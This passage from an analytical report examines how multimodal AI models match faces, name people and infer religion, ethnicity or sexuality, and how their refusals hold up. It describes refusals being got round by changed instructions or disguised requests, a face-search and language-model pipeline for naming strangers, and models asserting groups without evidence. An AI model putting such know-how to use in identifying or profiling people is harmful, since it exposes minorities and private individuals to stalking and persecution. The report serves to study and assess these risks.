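Both models did worst on White people in IJB-C and on African people in RFW, where all eight models that gave usable scores also did worst on African people. So a claim that the models are biased against one group may hold for one set of photographs but not another.

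A simpler explanation for the much higher error rates on RFW is that it has fewer images per comparison. Each side of a comparison has an average of about 20 images in IJB-C but fewer than four in RFW, and the researchers averaged the model's scores over all possible pairings. A man with an album of photos of his ex-wife could therefore expect better results than a stranger with one photo. Even with all those images, Qwen2-VL-7B found only 26% of the true pairs on IJB-C at a false-match rate of 0.1%.

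The table uses a different threshold for each group. A police force would probably use one threshold for everybody, which can make the differences between groups much larger. With a single threshold on RFW, FaceLLM-8B's false-match rate was about 61% for the worst-affected group and 13% for the least affected. These error rates are too high for any police force to use the system, and one that did would wrongly accuse members of some groups far more often than others.

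The comparison becomes unreliable at stricter thresholds. The IJB-C test has only about 670 comparisons between African people, including some true matches, so fewer than one false match is expected at a false-match rate of 0.1%. A single false match could therefore make a model look biased against this group. An inaccurate model can also look fair. Ovis1.5 was close to guessing on RFW but had the most even false-match rates of any model.

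How researchers ask the question may also affect which group a model does best on. In FaceRecBench, where models answered yes or no, Qwen2-VL-7B was most accurate on RFW's white faces (76.7%) and least accurate on its African faces (60.4%). When Öztürk and colleagues asked the same model for a score, it did best on East Asian faces. Their comparisons also used several pictures per person, so the wording may not be the only cause of the difference.

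*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) found yet another pattern in Gemini, a commercial model. Gemini was right about 90.0% of face pairs on average, but only 80.1% for Asian women, compared with 94.5% for both Black women and white men. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model matches faces from a particular minority therefore has to test it on that minority, using the kind of photographs an attacker would have.

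### Explanations of a match

A general model can explain its answer in words, which dedicated face-matching software normally can't. An explanation may make a match more convincing to a police officer or a court, so it matters whether the explanation describes what is in the pictures.

*Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o pointed to relevant details such as the eyelids, eyebrows and jawline, and sometimes corrected the mistakes of a dedicated face-recognition system. Gemini did not give meaningful explanations in the same tests.

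*MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026) used harder pictures, including surveillance images and faces turned far from the camera. It found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often supported correct answers with features that nobody could check in the pictures, or that weren't there. In one example, GPT-4o correctly matched a face in profile with one seen from the front. Its reasons included similar ears, a similar nose and a consistent hairline, although it noted that the angle made some features hard to see.

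Sony and colleagues don't say what share of the explanations had this fault. They did measure how clearly explanations for true matches differ in wording from those for false ones, but they acknowledge that an explanation can pass this test and still contain invented details.

The models were also tested with results from dedicated face recognition systems. Given both the similarity scores and the match decisions, GPT-4o accepted 75.1% of the true pairs and rejected 98.6% of the false ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 95.9% and rejected 91.2%. A commercial face recognition system alone accepted 99.69% of the true pairs and rejected all the false ones. In this test, asking GPT-4o to review the commercial system's results would probably have lost correct matches.

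Even an accurate description of two faces can support the wrong conclusion. Estrada-Real and colleagues report that all four of their models gave a high score to one pair of different people. The models correctly described features that the two faces shared, but those features are common. In the infrared tests, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues found that a model partly justified a correct answer by citing glasses and a beard, which a person can remove.

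Explanations can still help reveal errors. In a group photograph, for example, Gemma 4 could detect from two other models' explanations that they had compared the wrong people. An explanation can therefore help check which face a model compared, but it should not count as additional evidence that the match is right.

### People a model already knows

Naming people from memory gives very different results from comparing faces, because a person's fame matters more than the quality of the photograph. In an informal test in July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-VL all named Barack Obama from a campaign photograph. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at first but named him after the instructions changed, so their refusals did not mean that they had failed to recognise him.

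It is hard to tell whether a model recognises faces or guesses names from context. In one example, models were shown a poster, newer than their training data, of the cast of the 2025 *Fantastic Four* film in costume. Gemini named all four actors correctly. Llama 4 Scout recognised the title but listed actors from an earlier *Fantastic Four* film, and Mistral Small 3.2 mixed up several casts. Llama and Mistral were apparently using the context, and would have seemed to recognise the faces if the cast had never changed.

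Context also led Mistral Small 3.2 to misidentify Priscilla Chan in a picture with her husband, Mark Zuckerberg. It named her as Sheryl Sandberg, his former colleague, who doesn't look like Chan but often appears in photographs with him.

The man who ran the test also submitted his own profile picture. None of the models named him, even after the change of instructions, although a web search for his name brings up that picture. Four pictures are too few to give an accuracy rate, and newer models may recognize more people. Still, one easily found online picture does not seem to have been enough for these models to learn to identify a face.

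Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it further on photographs of particular people, so an attacker might be able to teach it faces it doesn't know. *DP^2-VL* (2026) describes a dataset for testing whether a model trained in this way can later recognise those people in new pictures and recall facts connected with them. The dataset covers seven kinds of everyday scene, with ten people in each and about 25 images per person. Training a model this way would suit someone who already has many pictures of the people they want to find, such as a school or an employer, but it would not help a stalker who has one photograph of a stranger.

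### When a search supplies the name

Image search can let a model identify a person who wasn't in its training data. Ordinary reverse image search looks for copies of a picture or similar pictures, so if a local newspaper has published the same photograph with a caption naming the person, the model only has to read the caption.

*SimpleSearch-VL* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works along these lines, although it is meant for general questions about pictures and not for identifying private people. The agent chooses an image, or part of one, to search for. The search returns thumbnails of possible matches, with the titles and addresses of the pages that contain them. The agent checks whether each thumbnail really matches before it relies on the page, because a result can look plausible but show something else. It can then open the page or search again using what it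 has found.

The agent can easily check the result when the search finds a copy of the same photograph. If the search finds a different photograph of someone who looks similar, the agent has to compare faces again, with all the errors described above. It could then take the wrong name from a caption that identifies the other person without qualification.

Face search engines do the harder job of finding other pictures of the same person. PimEyes lets the public upload a photo of a face and search the web for matches, and Clearview AI sells a similar service to police forces. These services use dedicated face recognition, so they do not depend on a general model's ability to match faces.

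In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a project that combined such a service with a language model. One of them wore Meta's camera glasses and looked at strangers. Software picked out the faces and sent them to a face search engine, a language model worked out a name from the resulting pages, and people-search websites supplied details such as home addresses. The students showed it working on people they had just met and did not release the code.

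I-XRAY showed that the combination was possible, but its accuracy rate can't be calculated from the video because Nguyen and Ardayfio did not publish how many strangers it failed to name or named incorrectly. The people it identified in the video may also have had an unusually large number of pictures online.

No published test seems to give a model photographs of private individuals, let it use image or face search, and count how often it finds the right name. The closest is probably *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers more than 50 models. Its reasoning tests use 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written description. The material includes faces, fingerprints, names, addresses and travel details, and the model has to work out which pieces belong to the same person.

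GPT-5 was right on 91% of the questions it answered and Qwen3-VL on 88%, although GPT-5 refused nearly half of the questions. The people are invented, so the models could not have known them from training. But a model may link two documents by a printed name without comparing the faces, and it doesn't have to search for evidence because the benchmark supplies it all. The results show that models can assemble a file on a private person once somebody has collected the material.

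### What a general model adds to face search

Someone who can use a face search engine gains little from a general model's own ability to match faces, because dedicated systems are more accurate at strict thresholds and far faster. A government with its own database is even less likely to need the help. In 2025, for instance, US immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that checks a person's face against government photographs.

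The general model probably helps after the match. A face search may return a wedding photographer's gallery, a race result and an old staff page, and somebody has to work out which of the names on these pages belongs to the face. In I-XRAY, the face search engine recognised the face and the language model then read the pages to find the name, so the students did not have to read them for every stranger.

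A model that combines clues could also make a weak face match much more useful. Suppose somebody searches for Nadia's face among all 500,000 residents of her city. With a false-match rate of 0.1%, the search produces about 500 false matches. If one resident in a hundred is a nurse, about five of these people are nurses. If a tenth of the city lives in her district, the expected number of those nurses who also live there is less than one. The clues from her posts and her kitchen window would then remove nearly all the wrong faces, provided the attacker could find out where each person worked and lived.

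As with the earlier arithmetic, one error can make the result wrong. If the search missed Nadia, the process might leave only an innocent nurse who looks a little like her. Estrada-Real and colleagues point to documented cases in which people who relied on face recognition alone identified the wrong person as a criminal. A model that adds a job, an address and a fluent explanation to a false match could make such a mistake harder to notice.

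## Inferring religion, ethnicity and other group membership

The search for Nadia started with her religion. A police force that already has a list of the city's residents could skip the rest of the search, because it could use a tool that sorted the residents by religion to decide whom to arrest.

### Three kinds of evidence

A model can draw on explicit signs, indirect signs or facial appearance. An explicit sign is something people say or display to show their membership, such as a turban, a crucifix on the wall or a post that begins "As a Baha'i". An indirect sign only correlates with membership, such as a surname, a dialect, a neighbourhood or a shop that closes every Saturday. Facial appearance is all that remains in a picture cropped to exclude clothes, jewellery and background.

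Explicit signs of group membership are usually reliable but often missing. Many Christians never wear a cross, so a search for crosses would have high precision but low recall. Signs can also mislead, since some people wear a cross as jewellery and visitors to a Sikh temple cover their heads.

Indirect signs, such as names and addresses, are available for nearly everyone, but they are useful only to the extent that they differ between groups. A surname that only one community uses is almost as good as an explicit sign. The name Daniel is weak evidence of religion because it is common among Christians, Jews and people with no religion.

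Facial appearance is the weakest evidence of group membership. A face can suggest where some of a person's ancestors came from, but it can't show what the person believes, and neighbouring peoples often look alike. People also disagree about when a picture reveals ethnicity. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two or three people answer yes-or-no questions about what one could infer from each of 65 photographs. The raters agreed more than 90% of the time about medical or financial information, but only 55–68% of the time about more subjective matters such as race or ethnicity, emotional state and lifestyle (random answers would agree 50% of the time).

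A single accuracy figure hides these differences. Suppose a test asks a model to choose between two religions, and the model is right 95% of the time when the photograph contains an explicit sign and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If 80% of the test photographs contain a sign, the model scores 86%. If only 10% do, the same model scores about 55%.

A researcher therefore needs to know which evidence a model used. As in the geolocation tests, covering up a sign shows this better than asking the model. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 508 everyday videos from 58 Chinese participants. The models inferred personal attributes better than people did, but the objects they mentioned in their explanations were often not the ones that had helped. Mobile phones, which appear in many of the videos, lowered accuracy even when a model cited them as important.

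### Early tests on text and images

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test of whether language models can infer personal facts from ordinary writing. The researchers used 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, all from between 2012 and early 2016. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles and recording what they could infer about each person's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then dropped the labels they were unsure of, which left 1,066.

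GPT-4, the best of nine models, matched 85.5% of these labels with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). In an example modelled on the real comments, someone complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. When software masked places, dates, ages and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%.

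Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, then studied images in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*. They collected images from Reddit, mostly choosing ones without people, such as pictures of bedrooms and kitchens. They labelled each image by sight, with web searches where necessary, and discarded any label that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted. The best model, GPT-4V, got 77.6% of the 554 labels right, and 76.4% of the labels for images that showed no part of a person. In one picture it recognised the logo of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, on a dormitory wall and guessed that the occupant lived in Wisconsin. The labelling took about 40 hours and would have cost $1,400 at the university's pay rates, while GPT-4V took five minutes and cost $12.

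Both tests exclude posts and pictures from which the researchers could infer nothing. The scores therefore measure how often a model matches a careful human when there is something to infer. A randomly chosen post would usually reveal less.

Neither test scored religion, ethnicity, sexuality or political views. Tömekçe and colleagues left out race and mental health on ethical grounds. This is understandable, because labelling strangers by race would create the kind of list a persecutor wants. But the best-known early results therefore do not cover the facts that matter most for persecution.

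### What names reveal

Some of the best data on inferring group membership comes from political science, where researchers often have a list of voters and want to know how different ethnic groups vote. In the United States they commonly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a voter's race from census tables of how common each surname is in each racial group and from the racial make-up of the place where the voter lives. Most countries and most religions have no such tables, so BISG can't be used for them.

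In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) tested whether language models could infer a voter's group without the tables. The models received each voter's name and region and chose from a fixed list of groups. Florida and North Carolina record voters' self-reported race, which served as the ground truth. Dasanaike drew 10,000 voters from each state, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people.

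Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 83.8% of the Florida voters. The older BISG software was right for 68.2% when it used only surnames and 78.0% when it also used first and middle names. Gemini's lead over the better version of BISG was about six percentage points overall but larger for Black voters, of whom Gemini identified 81.7% and BISG 67.0%.

Most models did worse. In a comparison of 35 models in four states, with each model set to its lowest reasoning level, only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the better version of BISG in all four. More reasoning sometimes made accuracy much worse. GPT-5.4 mini was right 73% of the time with reasoning switched off but 33% of the time with high reasoning, because it then labelled 91% of the voters as White.

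Models add more where no surname tables exist, as in Lebanon, where the electoral roll records each voter's religious sect and is not readily available online. Dasanaike tested 500 voters from each of the seven largest sects. This is how many of each the models recognised:

| Sect | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armenian Orthodox | 97.2% | 95.6% | 91.4% |
| Shia | 85.8% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
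| Sunni | 77.4% | 51.4% | 46.0% |
| Maronite | 72.6% | 63.6% | 75.0% |
| Druze | 55.4% | 49.6% | 25.8% |
| Greek Orthodox | 43.2% | 31.4% | 9.0% |
| Greek Catholic | 34.2% | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| Overall | 66.5% | 55.5% | 48.5% |

Gemini's overall accuracy was 66.5%, but few of these groups had accuracy close to that. Armenian names are so distinctive that a model can recognise nearly every Armenian Orthodox voter. Greek Catholic and Greek Orthodox families are hard to tell apart because they use much the same names. The Lebanese state would gain nothing from the model, because it already has everyone's sect on file. Dasanaike built surname tables from the roll, and a version of BISG that used them was right about 63% of the time. The model would mainly help someone who has a list of names but no access to the roll.

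Accuracy can also vary within one country, as it did in India. Dasanaike asked the models to sort people into the four categories India uses to reserve jobs and seats: Scheduled Castes (the Dalits, whom other castes long treated as untouchable), Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and everyone else. Gemini was right for 75.3% of people in land records from the state of Bihar, but for 57.7% of village heads in Rajasthan. It recognised 93.3% of Dalits in Bihar, where many have surnames that indicate their caste, and 56.0% in Rajasthan.

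An earlier paper, Dasanaike (2026), *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, compared totals with census figures in six countries. Gemini estimated that 13.9% of Indian voters were Muslim, close to the census figure of 14.2%. In Armenia it put the Yezidis, a small ethnic and religious minority, at 1.0%, against 1.2% in the census. These matches are limited evidence of accuracy because each sample had only 500 to 1,000 voters, so 1.0% is five to ten people. A correct total also doesn't mean that the model picked the right individuals, because people it wrongly adds to a group can offset members it misses.

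Some estimates were far too low. Gemini classified 0.2% of Costa Rican voters as Indigenous, compared with 2.4% in the census, and 4.0% of Chileans as Mapuche, compared with 9.9%. Many Indigenous Costa Ricans have Spanish names, so a list of names gives a model little evidence of who is Indigenous.

Memorised voter records probably don't explain the American results. The models kept their advantage over BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, which never post their voter files publicly. They also did about as well on invented names. The skill is also easy to copy. Dasanaike used about 1,200 of Gemini's answers to train a tiny open-weight model, and its accuracy on American voters rose from 7.3% to 75.7%. Anyone could run a model of that size on an ordinary computer, where no company could see the names or refuse to sort them.

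Dasanaike's eight countries don't include China, Myanmar, Iran or Pakistan, so these tests don't show how well models recognise Uyghur, Rohingya, Baha'i or Ahmadi names. Only the American, Lebanese and Indian data had a known answer for each individual. The Lebanese test left out smaller sects such as the Alawites. The Lebanese names were in Arabic, but the instructions to the models were in English, as they were in the early tests by Staab and Tömekçe and their colleagues.

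Names also have limits that better models won't remove. They mostly reflect the family someone was born into, so a woman who grew up Muslim and became a Christian will still have a Muslim name. A government hunting converts would learn little from a list of names, and usually even less if it were looking for gay people or supporters of a banned party.

### Faces and stereotypes

Physiognomy is the discredited practice of reading character from faces. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) tested whether image models have picked up similar ideas. They asked one model from Google and one from OpenAI to make each of 1,002 AI-generated faces look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian, and either gay or straight. They told the models not to add flags, symbols or other people.

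Datta and colleagues then trained simple image classifiers, which distinguished the "gay" faces from the "straight" ones 83–88% of the time. When both sets of faces came from the same instruction, the classifiers were right 50–53% of the time, which is close to guessing. The image models had therefore changed the faces in a consistent way.

This doesn't mean that anyone can see a person's sexuality in their face. The test took its correct answers from the instructions given to the image model, and the people in the pictures are generated, so they have no sexuality. A model can do well on the test by learning the image model's stereotypes, even if those stereotypes don't help it identify the sexuality of real people.

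The study's test on crime supports the same point. When Datta and colleagues asked for faces of people with and without criminal records, classifiers could also tell those apart 71–87% of the time, although a criminal record doesn't change a person's facial features.

The stereotypes also appeared in short character sketches that the models wrote of the people in the altered pictures, without being told how the pictures had been altered. The models more often gave the "gay" faces jobs in fashion and theatre, and more often mentioned sports such as soccer for the "straight" ones. A separate analysis measured how much a classifier relied on each part of the face. Hair accounted for nearly half of the total for female faces and about a quarter for male ones. This fits the stereotype that lesbians have short hair.

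Some earlier researchers claimed to predict sexual orientation from photographs of real people. Datta and colleagues cite critics who argue that any such success comes from how people present themselves, such as through grooming or style. If so, the software was using indirect signs that differ between cultures and change with fashion, and it would fail on someone who avoided them.

When Datta and colleagues showed the models a single face and asked whether the person was gay, both models consistently refused, so the study can't show how accurate their guesses would be. But a police force that got a model to answer anyway could arrest people who fit a stereotype, such as women with short hair, whether or not they are gay.

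### Answers without evidence

A careful model would give no answer when a picture contains no evidence about a person's group. Rahman, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Chart, Different Story*. They collected 820 real charts on subjects such as unemployment and life expectancy, removed any title or text that named a social group, and asked 12 models which of two groups each chart was more likely to represent. They explicitly allowed the models to abstain, which was always the right answer.

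The models hardly ever did. The study covers six pairs of groups (by race, income, age, gender, religion and immigration status), which gives 72 combinations of model and pair. In 58 of these the model never abstained, and in another 12 it abstained less than 5% of the time. This table shows some of the answers about religion:

| Model | Chose "Christian" | Chose "Muslim" | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
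| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 24.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 66.6% | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0% |

DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, a very small model, was the only one that often abstained. It gave no answer to 97% of the questions about gender and 77% of those about age, but it answered every question about religion. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model cautious about one attribute will be cautious about another.

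The wording of the question probably explains part of this. A model asked which group is "more likely" might reasonably choose the larger one. Many of the charts come from organisations that mostly cover rich countries, where most people are citizens and Christians outnumber Muslims. But group size can't explain why the answers changed depending on whether a chart showed something improving or getting worse. GPT-4o chose "White" for 85% of the improving charts and 50% of the worsening ones. It chose "low-income" for 59% of the improving charts and 87% of the worsening ones. The pattern for religion was weaker and inconsistent. GPT-4o chose "Christian" less often for the worsening charts, while Qwen3-VL-8B chose it more often.

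A model that names a religion when shown a graph of unemployment may well name one when shown a picture of an ordinary kitchen. However, results on charts may not carry over to photographs of people, and several of these models are more than a year old. An evaluation also needs pictures that contain no evidence of group membership, because a test made up only of pictures with such evidence would not reveal these unfounded answers.

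### When the group is small

A low base rate makes a search for members of a small group unreliable, as it did the ministry's search for its critics. Suppose a minority makes up 1% of a city of 100,000 people. A tool flags 95% of the minority's members (95% sensitivity, or recall) and correctly leaves 95% of everyone else unflagged (95% specificity).

If a city of 100,000 people has 1,000 members of a minority, a tool that flags 95% of members and 5% of everyone else will flag 950 members and 4,950 other people. Only about 16% of the people flagged belong to the minority. It would be true to call the tool "95% accurate", since it classifies 95% of all residents correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate.

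The Florida test provides real error rates for this calculation. Dasanaike's figures imply that Gemini wrongly labelled about 4.4% of non-Black voters as Black, but only about 0.3% of non-Asian voters as Asian. At the same error rates, if each group made up 1% of a population, about 16% of the people Gemini labelled as Black would be Black, and about 70% of those it labelled as Asian would be Asian. This gap would arise even though Gemini's recall was higher for Black voters (81.7%) than for Asian voters (72.8%). When a group is small, the proportion of correct labels depends far more on the share of outsiders a model wrongly includes than on the share of members it finds.

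These error rates would differ in practice, because Dasanaike's sample has equal numbers from four groups and the share of outsiders wrongly included depends on who the outsiders are. A minority would be harder to pick out if its neighbours had similar names.

### Several signs together

A persecutor with more than one piece of evidence can do much better than 16%. The value of a sign depends on how much more common it is among members than among other people. This number is called the likelihood ratio. For the tool above it is 95% divided by 5%, or 19. If the signs are independent, their ratios multiply:

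odds after = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃ …

The odds that a random resident belongs to the minority are 1 to 99. Suppose the tool looks at several photographs of each person, flags only those whose every photograph seems to show a member, and makes independent errors from one photograph to the next:

| Photographs | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
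| 1 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 2 | about 900 | about 250 | 78% |
| 3 | about 860 | about 12 | 99% |

Weak signs can combine in the same way. Ten independent signs, each twice as common among members as among others, have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000. Together they would raise the probability of membership from 1% to 91%, although none would look alarming by itself.

Photographs of the same person are seldom independent, though. Somebody who goes to a friend's religious festival may post five pictures of it, and a model that mistakes the first for evidence of membership will probably misread the other four too. If the model flagged half of the 4,950 wrongly flagged people again on a second photograph for the same reason, the share of correct flags would rise only from 16% to about 27%. A picture from another year, or a different kind of sign such as a surname, would add much more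 evidence.

In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn about a person from a set of pictures. They asked 251 volunteers to choose ten photographs each and to give the true answers for 12 attributes, which included age, income, health and personality but not religion or ethnicity. Their system describes each picture, compares the pictures in groups of three, and then uses a language model to combine the results and request any missing details. It was 10.8% more accurate than the best earlier methods and took about 3.5 minutes per person, compared with 11.5 minutes for a human. The researchers told the volunteers to pick pictures that hinted at these attributes, so most people's albums would probably reveal less.

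Additional material improves a model's inferences most when it contains a new kind of evidence. In a test on synthetic profiles in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), adding pictures to the text raised the models' average score for inferring sex from 18.5 to 92.9, presumably because the pictures showed the person. The average score for age rose from 7.2 to 44.0. No model scored above 6 for income.

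Scoring systems for privacy risk do not capture this accumulation well. Tsaprazlis and colleagues argue that harmless details can combine into a serious risk, and they sort details into four levels of severity. But their formula ranks an image with even one higher-level detail above any image with only lower-level details, however many there are. A photograph that shows someone's full name therefore always scores higher than one with a dozen clues to their job, home and habits, even if the name is common and the clues together fit only one person.

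### What European law covers

Two European Union laws restrict this kind of inference, each covering different kinds of evidence. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, covers personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Organisations may not process these data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

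Article 9 applies to inferences as well as direct statements. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner can fall under it, because the name may indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. A company that ran a customer list through a model to guess each person's religion would therefore probably need one of the article's exceptions.

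One exception covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves. It could apply to someone who writes "As a Baha'i" in an open forum, but would be hard to apply to Nadia, who only mentioned fasts and weddings. The GDPR also does not cover purely personal activities, so someone who asks a chatbot about the family next door may fall outside it. A separate directive allows police forces to process such data where it is strictly necessary and the law provides safeguards. Caste is not on the list, although a court might treat it as a form of ethnic origin.

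The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further on one narrow point by banning systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since February 2025. Biometric data means data about a person's body or behaviour that comes from technical processing, such as a facial image that software has analysed. The Act would clearly forbid a tool that claimed to detect gay people from their faces.

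The ban thus covers only inferences from biometric data, the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. It doesn't cover sorting people by surname, by what they write or by a cross around their neck, although the GDPR may. The ban also exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, including in law enforcement, and the Act as a whole doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

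It is less clear how the ban applies to general-purpose models. The Act defines a biometric categorisation system partly by its purpose, and chatbots are not generally built to sort faces by religion. An organisation that used one for that purpose could still be breaking the law, but the model's developer might not be. Neither law would stop a government outside the EU from sorting its own citizens.

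## Where refusals have held and where they have failed

If the law does not stop a stalker or a government, the model's refusal to help may be the last obstacle. Some developers test how well their models' refusals work and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's system cards for models that read images go back to 2023, so they show how one company's rules and measurements have changed.

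### What OpenAI trains its models to refuse

OpenAI trained GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, to refuse to name people in photographs. *GPT-4V Safety Study Uncovers Visual Jailbreaks and Privacy Dangers*, by the software company Galileo, reports that filters also checked every image for faces and that the model refused nearly all requests to name people. It adds that GPT-4V could still reveal someone's location by recognising a licence plate or a skyline.

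With GPT-4o, which can also process speech, OpenAI extended the rule to voices. The model should refuse to name a celebrity from a recording of them saying a random sentence. The rule covers only identification by voice, so if somebody reads out "four score and seven years ago", the model should still name Abraham Lincoln, because the words point to him. ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies, quotes this rule from the GPT-4o card.

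In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) published scores for two kinds of request in the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models. One was to name a person in a photograph. The other was to make an "ungrounded inference", a guess about someone that the picture doesn't support, such as what job a woman has or which of two people is more dangerous. OpenAI tested both with ordinary requests and with adversarial ones, which try to get round the refusal. This table shows how often each model refused:

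| Request | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a person, ordinary request | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name a person, adversarial request | 77% | 88% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary request | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial request | 82% | 81% | 92% |

A refusal rate of 95% protects people well against someone who asks once, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse similar ones. OpenAI does not say how many requests it tested, so it is unclear how precise these percentages are.

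The rule on ungrounded inference would cover guessing someone's religion from their face alone. It might not cover inferring it from a turban or a crucifix, because those are evidence of religion. The rule would then be strictest about guesses from faces, which reveal less about religion than those items do.

Agents that search the web raise a different problem because they can collect scattered facts about a private person. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers an agent that searches many websites and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for private information, such as a private person's home address, even if it is already online. It also added a blocklist and abuse monitoring for this agent.

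OpenAI tested the agent on 55 human-written requests and 200 synthetic ones. The released version handled 96% of the human-written requests and 98% of the synthetic ones correctly. A version that OpenAI calls "rails free", presumably because it lacked the protections, scored 69% and 78%. The protections therefore reduced failures from about 61 to about 6 in 255 requests. But outside testers, whose tests included personal information, still got around some of the agent's refusals by disguising what they wanted.

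### Scores that no longer appear

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still included tests on personal data. GPT-5 scored slightly lower than o3 on one of them, a difference OpenAI attributed to chance. But OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing this older set of tests and publish results on harder conversations instead, because recent models passed nearly all of the older tests.

The harder set in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has eight categories, which cover violent and non-violent crime, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore and sexual content. None covers personal data. The table of image tests covers hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but has no row for naming people or guessing things about them.

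OpenAI also used past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.6 would break its rules in everyday use. OpenAI left out conversations with images, so the forecast could not measure how often people get the model to name a stranger in a photograph.

GPT-5.6 may still refuse such requests, and OpenAI may still test them. A request to help track someone down might also count as non-violent crime. But an outsider can no longer use these tables to check whether newer models do better or worse than o3's 95%. Retiring a test makes sense when every model passes it, but o4-mini had failed 12% of the adversarial test on naming people.

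OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resists attempts to get round its refusals much better than GPT-5.6 did. One of the tests behind this claim uses a fixed set of adversarial requests about biology, violence and cybersecurity. That resistance may well extend to requests about people, but this test doesn't measure whether it does.

OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests. Developers measure these wrongful refusals, called over-refusals, because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing everything. In the card for o3, OpenAI reports that the model complied with 84% of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

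A rule against naming strangers from their faces causes little over-refusal, because few people need a chatbot to do this. A rule against identifying where photographs were taken would cause much more, because most people who ask are probably planning a holiday or sorting old pictures.

### How much of a location to reveal

Yang et al. tested whether models can tell harmless cases from sensitive ones. Their benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which holds that sharing information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, someone who posts a picture of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas probably doesn't mind if others recognise the place, but someone who posts a picture of a protest outside the parliament in Kyiv may not want a model to work out where the protesters were.

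The researchers started with more than 100,000 photographs from public geolocation datasets. They used a small model to flag sensitive content, and people then reviewed the flagged photographs and kept 1,200. Of these, 31% show bystanders in the background, 30% show people who happened to be in the foreground, 15% are selfies or posed portraits, and 11% show sensitive events such as protests.

Annotators answered six questions about each picture, including whether a face was visible and whether the photographer seemed to want to show the location. They then chose the most precise location a model should reveal, which could be a continent or region of the world, the country or city, or the exact place. Under the guidelines, continent or region was the default for politically sensitive events, illegal acts and children. On 200 photographs that two people labelled separately, their agreement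 on this choice was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later reused 1,198 of the photographs and counted the labels. Annotators had chosen to withhold the location for 485 (40%), allow the country or city for 240 (20%) and allow the exact place for 473 (39%).

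These labels record what annotators thought was appropriate, since nobody asked the photographers. Some photographers probably attached the coordinates themselves, because geolocation datasets usually get their correct answers that way. The set also contains few homes, with only 2.5% of the pictures, or about 30, in the categories for private spaces. VLM-GeoPrivacy is therefore more informative about bystanders and protesters than about a woman hiding from her former husband, whose situation DoxBench covers better.

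### Three ways of asking

Yang et al. asked the models about the same photographs in three ways. The first was a plain question about where the picture was taken. The second was a series of ordinary questions that narrowed down the location, starting with the country. The third was adversarial and used a known method of getting around refusals.

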